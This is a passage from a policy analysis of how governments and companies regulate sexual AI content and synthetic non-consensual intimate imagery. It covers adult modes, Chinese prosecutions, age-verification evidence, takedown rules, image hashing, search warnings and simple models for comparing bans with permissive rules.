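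This permissive regime suits the people Mink and colleagues interviewed, who valued exploring unusual sexual interests, because no company records their requests. Its main drawback is that people can use the same files to make synthetic NCII, and nobody can refuse the request.

Even where the law allows sexual AI content, payment companies may refuse to serve the sites that host it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mention a site for sharing image models that turned to cryptocurrency after its mainstream payment processor withdrew. The withdrawal raised the site's costs, but it also meant the processor could no longer press the site for better moderation.

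### Adult modes at OpenAI and SpaceXSI

OpenAI has announced restricted access to sexual content but has not launched it. In early 2025 it changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, so that the only sexual content it prohibited was content involving minors (Wilkins, *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*). That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised erotica for verified adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how he defended the decision against critics, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American group that campaigns against pornography.

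According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the planned mode would let adults have lewd conversations with ChatGPT but not make explicit pictures, sound or video. A text-only mode can't produce fake nudes, though a user could still ask for a sexual story about a colleague. OpenAI's own council on wellbeing appeared to oppose even this limited plan. The company was already under scrutiny over its chatbot's effects on users, as Nolan (2025) notes in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*.

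OpenAI missed its early 2026 target for ChatGPT's adult mode and then put the mode on indefinite hold. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate on other products, the same reason it gave for closing its video app, Sora. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time. In September 2026 the mode had no launch date and the usual limits on erotic requests still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Techweez (2026) reports that Google and Anthropic also restrict explicit content.

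Elon Musk's company SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, released sexual features before it restricted them. Grok's "Spicy" mode turned AI-made images into sexualised video clips. The Tatva reports that after the January 2026 scandal over edited photos, the company banned bikini edits of real people but still let users make similar pictures of imaginary characters, and that Musk defended this as the American standard for adult content. The current policy, in force since 14 August (SpaceXSI, 2026), forbids users to undress real people, place them in a sexual context or depict anyone's likeness pornographically. It has no clause against sexual content about fictional adults.

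Grok's age checks were weak. *AI Risk Assessment* (Common Sense Media, 2026), published in January by an American children's media charity, rated the chatbot's overall risk "unacceptable" and criticised its age verification. At the time, Apple's store rated the app suitable from age 13. Grok's developer also has a commercial reason to keep restrictions light. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) reports that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic.

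In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok. Oregon alleges that they used Spicy mode to attract users without providing standard protections, such as adequate testing before release and filters on requests and results (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The company replies that it now screens every request before making an image and checks every result, and that abusers worked hard to get around its safeguards.

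The courts have not ruled, but Oregon's legal approach could work elsewhere. It relies on a consumer-protection statute, so the state doesn't need a special law on sexual AI but has to show that the company misled people about its safeguards. A company that advertises conditions for its adult content can then be liable for failing to apply them. The weakness is that a company can reduce its risk by promising less.

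### China's prohibition

Chinese criminal law punishes people who produce obscene material for profit, even if it shows no real person. Two recent cases applied it to AI. Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) covers the appeal of two people convicted over AlienChat, a companion app. Police detained its developers in April 2024, when it had 116,000 registered users, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). On 3 December 2026 a Shanghai court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit, but left the sentences unchanged. Xinhua's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes the other case, in which a court in the city of Yuyao jailed six people over a service that sold erotic chat and images.

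| | AlienChat | The Yuyao service |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | June 2023 | January 2025 |
| Money taken from users | 3.63 million yuan | 170,000 yuan (about $24,000) |
| Sample that experts judged obscene | 3,618 of 12,495 chats (29%) | More than 9,000 of 12,500 still images (over 72%) |
| Prison sentences | Four years and 18 months | Between three years one month and three years ten months |

AlienChat took about 20 times as much money as the Yuyao defendants, but the sentences were similar. All the Yuyao defendants were sentenced to more than two years, the American maximum for publishing synthetic NCII of an adult. The judge in that case, Zhu Zhanglin, said that courts should allow for how easily software produces large numbers of images, and should treat private, on-demand use differently from mass distribution.

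The defendants in Yuyao argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a system the developers had built, so the developers controlled the output and had produced it themselves. This reasoning would apply at least as well to a nudify tool, because the operator controls the system in the same way and there is also a victim.

A broader set of rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules repeat the ban on obscene content and forbid virtual partners for minors. Providers must not encourage emotional dependence, and must submit safety assessments to the authorities before launch. App stores must check that providers have submitted them.

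The rules don't forbid adults to have a virtual partner, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed companion services in response, as Fu (2026) reports in *‘I still miss him’*. Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words. The closures look like the over-compliance that followed FOSTA in the United States. The maximum fine of about $30,000 is trivial for these companies and probably doesn't explain the closures. But the authorities can also order a provider to stop its service, and few Chinese firms would want to test what counts as encouraging dependence.

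Some users tried to load their chat histories into other apps. The rules apparently don't reach providers based abroad, and Cao (2026), in *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI*, warns that foreign software can escape official scrutiny. The prohibition has made it dangerous to sell erotic chat within China, but nobody has published a count of how many users moved to other apps, so we can't tell how much erotic chat it has prevented.

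### Consent checks, likeness bans, labels and records

A government or company that chooses the restricted regime could require proof that the person shown agreed, the condition that follows most directly from the case for banning NCII. A provider could ask that person for a live video, match it against the uploaded photo and an identity document, and keep a signed release. This would stop the typical abuser, who has only a woman's photo, but not a man who can pressure his partner into appearing on camera. Performers would also have to give their legal names to a company that might leak them.

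A ban on real likenesses is simpler, because the provider doesn't have to judge anyone's consent. A general image generator can't reproduce a private person's face unless someone supplies a picture, so refusing sexual edits of uploaded photos would protect most private people. Famous people are harder to protect, because their pictures are often in the training data and a name may be enough to reproduce their faces. The ban would also stop performers from making sexual edits of their own pictures. SpaceXSI's policy makes no explicit exception for them, but it lists these bans under violations of privacy and publicity rights, and a performer could argue that she can't violate her own rights.

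Labels are a small burden. The Chinese rules make providers tell users that they are talking to software and, if a user seems addicted, remind them after every two hours of use. A label might help a fan who would otherwise send money to an AI copy of a performer. It does less to prevent attachment, since Li became attached to a boyfriend she knew was an AI. It does very little for the victim of a fake nude.

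Record-keeping lets investigators trace a disputed image to the person who ordered it and check that a performer was an adult who consented. The records also endanger the people in them. To prosecute AlienChat's developers, Chinese police drew on the intimate conversations of 150 paying customers who were not on trial themselves, and assessors found obscene material from 141 of them. A safer rule would make providers keep proof of consent for images of real people and quickly delete conversations about fictional characters.

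### What age-verification laws did

American states have tried age checks on a large scale, though for ordinary pornography sites. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and 25 states had active laws three years later, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three, applying intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. Many sites ignored these laws, while Pornhub blocked users in whole states.

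*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, tracked the browsing of about 550,000 Americans on computers and phones. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the paper uses a version of difference-in-differences to compare people who had just lost access with people elsewhere who had not. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours people had spent on the top adult sites.

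| What happened to the time | Hours out of 100 |
|---|---|
| It was on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| It stayed on restricted sites, through a virtual private network (VPN) | 30 |
| It moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| People stopped spending it on these sites | 10 |

Half the viewing was therefore beyond the laws' reach. People gave up only ten of the 50 hours that the restrictions affected. For the rest, they moved to other sites or used a VPN.

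*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, by Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), compares Google searches in states with and without age-verification laws, using a preregistered synthetic control analysis. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%. Searches for VPN services also rose.

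The 48.1% is much larger than the change in viewing time. In the browsing study, time spent on sites that ignored the law rose 20%, from 50 hours to 60. Both results can be right, because people who switch have to search for the new site, while regular visitors already know its address. The 51% fall may overstate the loss of interest, since a VPN can make a Google search look as if it came from another state.

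The Free Speech Coalition, the American adult industry's trade group and an interested party, has published more dramatic figures. Its *FSC Age Verification Infographic* lists increases in VPN demand of 1,150% in Florida and 275% in Texas. Demand can multiply from a low starting point without involving many people, so the browsing study is the better guide.

Age checks on European sites are no harder to avoid. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites, using two commercial VPNs to appear to be in places that don't require age checks. One site blocked both VPNs, and two others checked ages wherever the visitor appeared to be. Visitors could avoid the check on the other 151.

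These studies don't show how many children the laws kept out, because they measured everybody's browsing and searching, and adults probably account for most of it. A 12-year-old who comes across pornography by accident might well stop at a blocked page, while a determined 16-year-old could install a VPN. The laws may therefore work best for the youngest children, but that is a guess.

Weak results also create pressure for stronger measures. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) reports that lawmakers in some places are already discussing bans on VPNs, which many employees need for work. It also describes a proposed California law that would apply to every operating system, including free ones that volunteers maintain.

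People usually log in to a chatbot, unlike a pornography site. A company offering an adult mode can therefore check each account once, wherever the user appears to be, so a VPN would not get around the check. But the company still has to judge ages accurately. Since January 2026, OpenAI has been rolling out software that predicts whether a user is a minor. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, one in ten of them under 18, and the software judges 95% of each group correctly. It would treat 50,000 minors as adults and 450,000 adults as minors. Those adults would have to prove their age with a document or a face scan to use the adult mode.

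Users who are refused can also go elsewhere, as viewers of pornography did. Someone who dislikes a mainstream chatbot's age check can use a companion app without one or run an open model. Companies should still check ages, because a service with millions of teenage users can expose far more of them than a small one. But governments shouldn't expect age checks on the largest services to reduce adults' use of sexual AI content much.

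### Does lawful AI erotica replace abuse or feed it?

There is no direct evidence on whether people make more or less synthetic NCII after they gain access to lawful AI erotica. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what followed a law and a forum's closure, and the surveys of perpetrators asked about motives.

The indirect evidence is mixed. After January 2026, Grok refused more sexual edits of real people but still made sexual pictures of fictional ones. The requests ISD counted then fell sharply, and some users may have settled for fictional images. But Grok already made those before January, so its filters and fading publicity could explain the whole fall.

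Free pornography was already almost unlimited when nudify tools spread, and people used the tools anyway. This counts against the idea that legal sexual content substitutes for nonconsensual images, because someone who wanted only sexual images did not need a classmate's photo. AI erotica could still replace slightly more nonconsensual images than ordinary pornography does, because users can specify exactly what they want.

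The case for a feeding effect is no stronger. The few interviewees who told Mink and colleagues that they had made NCII also made other sexual AI content. They may have moved from that content to NCII as their skills grew, or they may have made both anyway. Lawful products might also fund technology that abusers then use.

Because few people make NCII, a small feeding effect could cancel a sizeable substitution effect. In the perpetrator survey that Hedrih describes, 3.2% of adults admitted involvement, or 32 in every 1,000. If lawful erotica led a tenth of them to stop, there would be about three fewer perpetrators. That benefit would vanish if the erotica also led three of the other 968 (0.3%) to start. A survey would need to be very large to detect a change that small.

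A company could help settle the question by launching an adult mode in some countries before others. Researchers could then compare visits to nudify sites in the two groups of countries before and after the launch. A mode that made images of fictional adults would be a better test than a text-only one, because text is a poor substitute for images. Until someone runs such a test, neither side should base its argument on this effect.

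### What performers stand to gain and lose

A performer can license a digital double, an AI version of herself that poses for fans or chats with them. The two sex workers in Mink and colleagues' study who used AI did something similar for themselves, and it saved them time. A double can't catch a disease or be assaulted by a client. It could be a real improvement for a performer who is ill, or who wants to stop filming but still needs the income.

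How well a licence protects a performer depends largely on its terms. Octavia Red objected to fakes that showed her in scenes she refuses to do, and a badly written licence could legally allow the same thing. A fair licence would list the acts it covers, end on a fixed date and let the performer stop the production of new images at any time, much as sex workers in New Zealand can turn down a client. Customers would still have the images they had already saved. The firm that owns the software will usually have more bargaining power, and it may also sell invented performers who compete with the real one.

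Performers who use AI therefore benefit from rules that allow it, while those who film every scene themselves might gain if governments limited synthetic competitors. Both groups depend on payment companies. In a survey by Majic and colleagues, as reported by Reason, 22.1% of the 440 sex workers had lost access to a payment processor. The Free Speech Coalition found that 63% of its sample had lost a bank account or a payment service. Both surveys probably attracted people with a grievance, so the true shares may be lower. But cam and pornography performers lost accounts along with the other respondents, even though their work is legal for American adults.

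Banning sexual AI content would give payment companies another reason to drop adult businesses altogether. Restricting it carries a smaller risk of the same kind, which a government could reduce by publishing the conditions a lawful business must meet. Payment companies could then ask a business for evidence of compliance and keep it as a customer.

### Free expression and harm to women as a class

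The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objects that age-verification laws burden adults' access to lawful material. Free-expression groups see sexual content as speech that the state should restrict only to prevent a definite harm, and fiction about adults has no identifiable victim. They also worry about how governments will use the power to restrict it. Fu reports a widespread suspicion in China that the AI companion rules were partly meant to raise the birth rate. Song Wenxin, a designer in Chengdu, said apps that keep women too absorbed to have children get banned. The stated reasons for the rules concern mental health, and the suspicion may be wrong, but vague rules make it hard to disprove.

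The argument that pornography harms women as a class doesn't depend on identifying a particular victim. The American feminists Andrea Dworkin and Catharine MacKinnon argued that pornography presents women as things for men's use, which lowers the standing of every woman. In the 1980s they drafted local laws that treated it as sex discrimination and would have let women sue the people who made and sold it. A federal appeals court struck down Indianapolis's version in 1985 as a restriction on speech. By Dworkin and MacKinnon's reasoning, AI erotica might be worse than film, because the user can ask for a female character who never refuses anything.

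The dispute is partly about evidence. If sexual AI content makes men more willing to mistreat women, free-expression groups would have to weigh that harm. The research on pornography that Mink and colleagues reviewed is inconclusive, and it may not answer this question for companion chatbots, which are newer and more interactive. The argument about men's behavior also fits some content better than others, since many of the users in China who mourned their companions were women with AI boyfriends.

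The dispute is also partly about principle. Someone who believes that pornography is itself a form of subordination can object to it without showing that it changes behaviour. But this objection applies at least as strongly to filmed pornography, because film uses real women. A government that allows filmed pornography would need a further reason to ban the fictional kind, such as evidence that choosing every detail of a character's behaviour affects users more than watching a film does.

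## Prevention and help for victims under a ban

A ban on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) doesn't delete the pictures already online, and police will catch only some of the people who make new ones. Harm reduction can work alongside a ban to limit the harm these images still cause. Needle exchanges were controversial because they helped people do something illegal more safely. That objection doesn't apply to harm reduction for NCII, since helping a woman get a fake nude taken down doesn't help the man who made it.

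### Getting an image taken down

Under notice and removal, the person shown tells a website where the image is and that she did not consent to it. The website then checks the report and deletes the image. Before 2026, American platforms mostly handled such reports about adults under their own rules, and federal law did not punish them for ignoring one. However, a platform that ignored a valid copyright complaint under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act could lose its protection from lawsuits.

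*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the University of Michigan, tested whether this difference mattered. The researchers generated nude pictures of five women who did not exist, and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts, and waited at least ten days to see whether X would remove any unprompted. Then, posing as the women, they reported half the posts as copyright violations and half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity.

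| | Copyright report | Nudity-policy report |
|---|---|---|
| What the form required | Name, email, street address, link to the original, legal statement | Name, email, official identification |
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| Action against the posting accounts | Temporary suspension of all five | None |

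This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. X removed all the reported copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions. Even with only five cases on each side, all five removals would fall on the copyright side by chance only once in 252 times.

Li, quoted in Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026), concludes that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies". That is the most likely explanation, though the copyright and nudity reports differed in other ways. The copyright message was longer, because X had asked for more detail when the team tried a short one. The nudity form also required identification, which may have counted against reports about women who did not exist. The audit covered one company, and the posts averaged only eight views, so X might have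 treated a widely seen picture differently.

Copyright is a poor tool for most victims. They can't use it against photographs that someone else took. X also passes the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the image, which could endanger a woman whose former partner is stalking her. When the researchers reported one copy of a picture in an early test, an identical copy stayed online, even if the same account had posted both.

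### The American 48-hour rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives legal force to the kind of report that X ignored. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. If X now ignored 25 valid requests and each counted as one violation, it could owe about $1.3 million.

There is little evidence yet on how well the rule works. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline for a way to report an image. These checks show which reporting forms existed, but not how quickly anyone acts on reports. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) examined the reporting systems of seven large services, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. It found that most kept a reported image visible instead of hiding it as a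 precaution, and that a report sometimes removed the image only from the reporter's own view.

Victims can complain to the Federal Trade Commission if a platform misses the deadline, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. But no company or agency appears to have published how many images platforms have removed since the rule took effect, or how quickly. Harlan and colleagues note that the Act does not require platforms to include these figures in their transparency reports, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges companies to publish them voluntarily. Repeating the Michigan audit would be even more informative, because the researchers would know exactly how many reports they had sent.

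The rule's main danger is false notices. According to Techdirt, the Act sets no penalty for requests made in bad faith and does not require platforms to offer an appeal. It also shields platforms from claims over content they remove in good faith. If a moderator thinks a request has only a 1% chance of being valid, leaving the image up still carries an expected penalty of about $530, while deleting it costs the platform almost nothing. False reports could therefore lead platforms to remove a performer's lawful work, as Hany Farid warned. Platforms may also do little to check requests. In the Michigan audit, X deleted 25 pictures at the request of copyright owners who did not exist.

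Congress could reduce this risk and keep the deadline by letting the uploader appeal and prove consent while the picture stays hidden, and by penalising people who knowingly file false requests. A performer might lose a few days' income during a dispute, but a real victim's picture would not be on display while the platform decided.

### Blocking copies without sending the picture

Image matching helps platforms find copies that nobody has reported. It uses a hash, a short string of digits that software calculates from a picture. In a simplified version, the software divides the picture into 64 squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest. A smaller or slightly blurred copy produces nearly the same 64 digits, while about half the digits differ for an unrelated picture. Platforms already use hashes to block known child sexual abuse material before it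 appears.

The British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII, a service for adults. The victim's own phone or computer calculates the hash of the picture she selects, and she sends only the hash, so she doesn't have to give a stranger a nude photo of herself to get it removed. Participating companies compare the hash with the pictures on their services and review any match. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children offers a similar service for images of people under 18. The American law's duty to remove copies should make matching more useful, and SWGfL's *The Take It Down Act Comes into Force* calls the law a significant milestone.

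Matching works much less well against newly generated pictures. Each new fake has its own hash, even if the maker started from the same photo, so it won't match anything on a list of known images. If a man makes 20 fakes of a colleague and she has copies of only three, she can't hash the other 17, and they can still go online unnoticed. Forums devoted to such images have no reason to join the scheme. Matching is therefore most useful for a picture that people keep reposting on mainstream sites, such as a private photo leaked by a former partner.

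Platforms could look for the victim's face instead, which would catch some new fakes. But they would then have to scan the faces in everyone's sexual images, and could reveal the identities of performers who work under stage names. This seems too intrusive in most cases, though a platform could reasonably offer a face search of its own site to a woman targeted by a sustained campaign.

### Helplines and schools

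The law leaves most of the work to victims. As Li told Hindi, they have to search for the images, document them, report them, and start again when they reappear elsewhere. Harlan and colleagues cite research by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which 95% of interviewees were dissatisfied with how platforms responded. People whose reports succeeded quickly may have been less likely to take part, but even a much lower rate of dissatisfaction would be poor.

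A trained caseworker can take over much of this work. The TAKE IT DOWN Act lets an authorised person file a removal request for the victim, so she might not have to look at the pictures repeatedly. This could also help a sex worker who doesn't want to deal with a platform directly. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative runs a 24-hour helpline in the United States, and SWGfL runs one in Britain. Capacity is the obvious difficulty. Harlan and colleagues cite an official American survey that found more than 2.3 million women had had intimate images, real or fake, shared without consent. If 1% of them called a helpline over one year, it would have to open 63 new cases every day. Governments could use the penalties that platforms pay to help fund helplines.

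Schools need their own procedures because a victim may sit in the same classroom as the maker. Most prevention advice was written for teenagers who send out pictures of themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Think Before You Share evaluation report* (2025) describes a British campaign meant to help teenagers resist pressure to share their own or anyone else's images. The advice about other people's images still applies to fakes, but the advice about one's own can't protect a girl whose classmate altered her school photo, since she shared nothing sexual. A campaign about nudify tools should concentrate on the people who might make a fake or pass one on.

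A school can act on an incident long before a court does. It can move the maker, rather than the victim, to another class, tell the parents, and help the victim submit a hash of the image the same day. Staff should not copy or forward the image, even as evidence, because it is sexual abuse material depicting a child. They should call the police promptly about serious cases, such as threats or sales, so that school discipline does not conceal a crime. No trial appears to have compared ways for schools to respond, so these steps rest more on judgement than on evidence.

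### Warnings to people who search for abuse

Warnings are aimed at people looking for abusive material and interrupt them as they search. A search engine or pornography site can respond to a suspicious search with a message about the law or the harm to victims, often with a link to confidential help. Researchers first tested such messages on decoy websites. In *Warning Messages to Prevent Illegal Sharing of Sexual Images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised experiment to see whether warnings would discourage men from visiting a fake site that offered free pornography. Across the decoy experiments, warnings that mentioned tracing or the police made significantly more people turn back. Three larger trials have since tested warnings on real searches for child sexual abuse material.

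| Trial | What changed | Further searches | Use of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub in Britain, 2022–23 | A chatbot joined the existing warning | 0.080% of searches triggered a warning in July 2022, against 0.101% a year earlier | 490 visits to a help site from about 2.8 million displays |
| Google, 2025 | A warning about consequences and help replaced one about reporting | Repeat searches were 3.8 percentage points lower than expected | 0.73% of sessions included a click on a help service |
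| A dark-web search engine, 2025 | Nine new messages replaced an older page | No detectable change | Clicks on help links rose from 8.73% to 15.67% of warnings |

In the first trial, British users of Pornhub saw a warning if they entered a banned term. The site's operator lists more than 28,000 such terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*. From March 2022 a chatbot also appeared, with prewritten answers and buttons leading to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning did so only once. However, many people might have stopped after one search anyway, and the evaluators had no data from before the warnings began.

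The evaluators' comparison of three Julys is more useful. In July 2023, the operator switched the chatbot off for about four weeks, and 0.088% of searches triggered a warning. That was more than in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, but less than in July 2021, before it existed. The chatbot may therefore have slightly reduced such searches, though the operator had also changed the warning's wording twice in the preceding two months. The evaluators traced only 46 people who contacted the helpline to the warning or chatbot. They wrote the report for the Internet Watch Foundation, which operated the chatbot.

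The Google trial had a stronger design. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that received a new warning with five where Google showed none, before and after the change. The fall of 3.8 points has a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 5.0. It measures how much the new warning improved on the old one, not the effect of having a warning at all. Some people may have switched to another search engine, but support services' own records also showed more visitors, including about 33 more a day in Britain. Several of the researchers worked for Google.

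The third trial took place on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who its users are. One search engine there blocks searches for child abuse material and shows a page offering help. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight persuasive messages against a neutral one. Each persuasive message was about the law, the harm to children, the ability to change, or the searcher's own distress. On days when the site chose messages at random, all eight drew more clicks than the neutral message. The most effective said that viewing the images adds to the harm children suffer. Its odds ratio of 1.76 implies that roughly 20% of people clicked, compared with 12% for the neutral message.

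Even the neutral message drew more clicks than the old page, probably because the new layout was clearer, and this gain accounts for about half of the overall rise. Nobody knows how many of those who clicked finished the self-help programme. The click rate was higher than on Google or Pornhub, but that doesn't show that dark-web users are more willing to change, because this page offered them no search results to look at instead.

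Research on warnings about non-consensual intimate images (NCII) is at an earlier stage. *Think Twice Before You Search* (Rao and Thakur, 2025) examines warnings for people who search for such images, because searching can lead to sharing or making them. No trial appears to have reported results yet. A legal warning might deter someone who believes that nudifying a photo is lawful, but a message about harm seems unlikely to stop a man who wants to hurt his former partner. Search engines could test warnings by showing them to a random half of the people looking for nudify tools and comparing how many in each half go on to visit one. The warnings should also include help for victims, because some of the people searching will be victims.

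### Could synthetic material replace the abuse of children?

All five models of sex-work law forbid the involvement of minors, and the governments that allow adult AI erotica still ban sexual images of children. Some people apply the substitution argument even to this gravest class of content and argue for an exception for wholly synthetic material. They say a person with a sexual interest in children might use pictures that involve no real child instead of seeking images of real abuse or abusing a child himself.

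Child-protection bodies reject it, partly because much of this material does involve real children. A nudify tool starts with a photo of a real child. The Internet Watch Foundation has also reported that offenders use pictures of known victims to generate new ones, so someone abused years ago can appear in new images. A seller could claim that no real child was involved in making his pictures, but a buyer or a police officer would have no practical way to check.

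The argument also assumes that demand is fixed. Umbach and colleagues cite research in which most people who admitted viewing abuse material said they first came across it by accident. Scanlan and colleagues cite evidence that many new users had no earlier sexual attraction to children. If exposure can create an interest, a legal supply would draw in people who would never have gone looking. This evidence is imperfect because offenders have reasons to play down their intentions, but supporters of the exception have no better evidence that demand would stay the same.

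When police find a realistic picture, they have to work out whether it shows a real child who needs rescuing, so more synthetic pictures mean more time spent on children who don't exist. If synthetic material were legal, defendants could also claim that their pictures were synthetic, and prosecutors might have to identify the child to prove otherwise.

Nobody could ethically test the substitution claim, because a trial would mean giving this material to people with a sexual interest in children and waiting to see whether they abused a child. The uncertainty will therefore remain, and children would be harmed if lawmakers relied on the claim and it was wrong. Some people do want help to avoid offending, as supporters of the exception say, but anonymous helplines and therapy can provide it without supplying images. Umbach and colleagues describe early evaluations of online programmes as promising,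 though they call for more rigorous ones.

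## Comparing the regimes with numbers

Judging a law by the harm it leaves behind requires estimating that harm. Two short formulas, one for bans and one for rules that allow lawful content, show which facts the estimate depends on and therefore what governments should measure. They can't give a reliable forecast, because nobody has measured most of the inputs for synthetic NCII. The values below are illustrations unless the text names a study.

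### When a ban reduces harm

Suppose an activity causes 100 units of harm. A ban disrupts a share of it, *c*, for example by closing the sites where it happens. Of the activity that the ban disrupts, a share *d* moves elsewhere and the rest stops. Each unit that moves does *k* times as much harm in its new place. Adding the harm that stayed put to the harm that moved gives:

harm after = harm before × (1 − c × (1 − d × k))

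With c = 0.6, d = 0.8 and k = 1, the ban does not affect 40 of the 100 units, and 48 of the other 60 reappear elsewhere. Harm falls by only 12%, to 88, although the ban disrupted most of the activity. If the new places are 30% more harmful (k = 1.3), the 48 units count as 62.4, and harm rises by 2.4%.

Tougher enforcement of the ban disrupts more activity, which reduces harm if d × k is below 1 and increases it if d × k is above 1.

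| c (share disrupted) | d (share of that which moves) | k (relative harm there) | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | −12% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | +2.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | −18% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 | +3.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | −30% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −21% |

In these examples, cutting the share of users who move to another site from 0.8 to 0.5 does more good than raising the share disrupted from 0.6 to 0.9. This favours action by several intermediaries at once, since a user who loses a site can move only if another is easy to find. In practice the two shares are linked, because each extra closure leaves users fewer places to go.

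If d × k exceeds 1 for a ban on NCII, the government should first change how it enforces the ban, for instance by also pursuing the new hosts. The result wouldn't justify legalising NCII, because a victim's claim to have a site closed doesn't depend on where its users go next.

### What studies have measured

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* gives values for *c* and *d* from browsing data on American age checks. The laws disrupted 50 of every 100 viewing hours, and 40 of those 50 continued through a VPN or on another site, so c = 0.5 and d = 0.8. With k = 1, the formula gives a 10% fall, which restates the study's own result. Viewing time is only a stand-in for harm. *k* matters for the ten hours that moved to other sites, since only those could have become more harmful. The 30 hours that continued through a VPN were on the same sites as before. The ten hours would need to be twice as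 harmful to cancel the benefit.

Zeng and colleagues estimated *d* for sex advertising in each month after Backpage and Craigslist closed. Break-even depends only on *d* and *k*, so each estimate implies a value of *k* at which the closures would stop helping.

| Month after the closures | New advertisements elsewhere per advertisement lost (d) | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
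| 4 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 1.4 |

After one month, less than a tenth of the lost advertising had reappeared, and a researcher who stopped then would have concluded that the rest was gone for good. The share that reappeared averaged about 0.4 over the whole period, but the monthly figure was still rising when the data ended. The estimate for month seven is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.92, which puts the break-even *k* between 1.1 and 1.9.

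Because sellers may now advertise on several sites at once, the share of people who moved could be lower than 0.73.

### When a permissive rule reduces abuse

Allowing lawful sexual AI content may bring in more users, and it may also lead some people to choose fictional images instead of fakes of real people. If *g* is the growth in users and *f* is the fall in the share of users who target real people, then:

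abuse after = abuse before × (1 + g) × (1 − f)

Suppose a million people use sexual AI tools and 3% of them, or 30,000, target real people. If the number of users grows by 50%, that share must fall by more than a third, to below 2%, for the number of abusers to drop. In general, the break-even fall in the share, *f*, is *g* ÷ (1 + *g*), where *g* is the growth in users. Growth of 10% therefore requires a fall of about 9%, and a doubling of users requires the share to halve.

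The share of abusers can fall even when their number does not. If all 500,000 new users make only pictures of fictional people, and existing users behave as before, the share of abusers falls from 3% to 2% while their number stays at 30,000. A company could truthfully announce that abusive users had become a third less common, even though there were just as many victims. To show that lawful content replaces abuse, researchers would have to find that more existing abusers stopped than new users started abusing.

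The formula also counts people rather than images. If better software leads each remaining abuser to make twice as many fakes, abuse can rise even when the number of abusers falls.

### Two regimes side by side

A country that wants less synthetic NCII could ban all software that makes sexual images, or it could allow the software for fictional adults and require a filter that blocks images of real people. If the ban has c = 0.5, d = 0.8 and k = 1, and the permissive rule brings 20% more users but cuts the abusive share by 25%, both reduce abuse by 10%.

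The two regimes differ in how much lawful content they prevent. Suppose people made 100,000 sexual images a month before the change, of which 3,000 were NCII. If the ban reduces both kinds by 10%, it prevents 300 abusive images and 9,700 lawful ones, or about 32 lawful images for each abusive one. The permissive rule prevents as much abuse and very little lawful content, apart from what the filter blocks by mistake.

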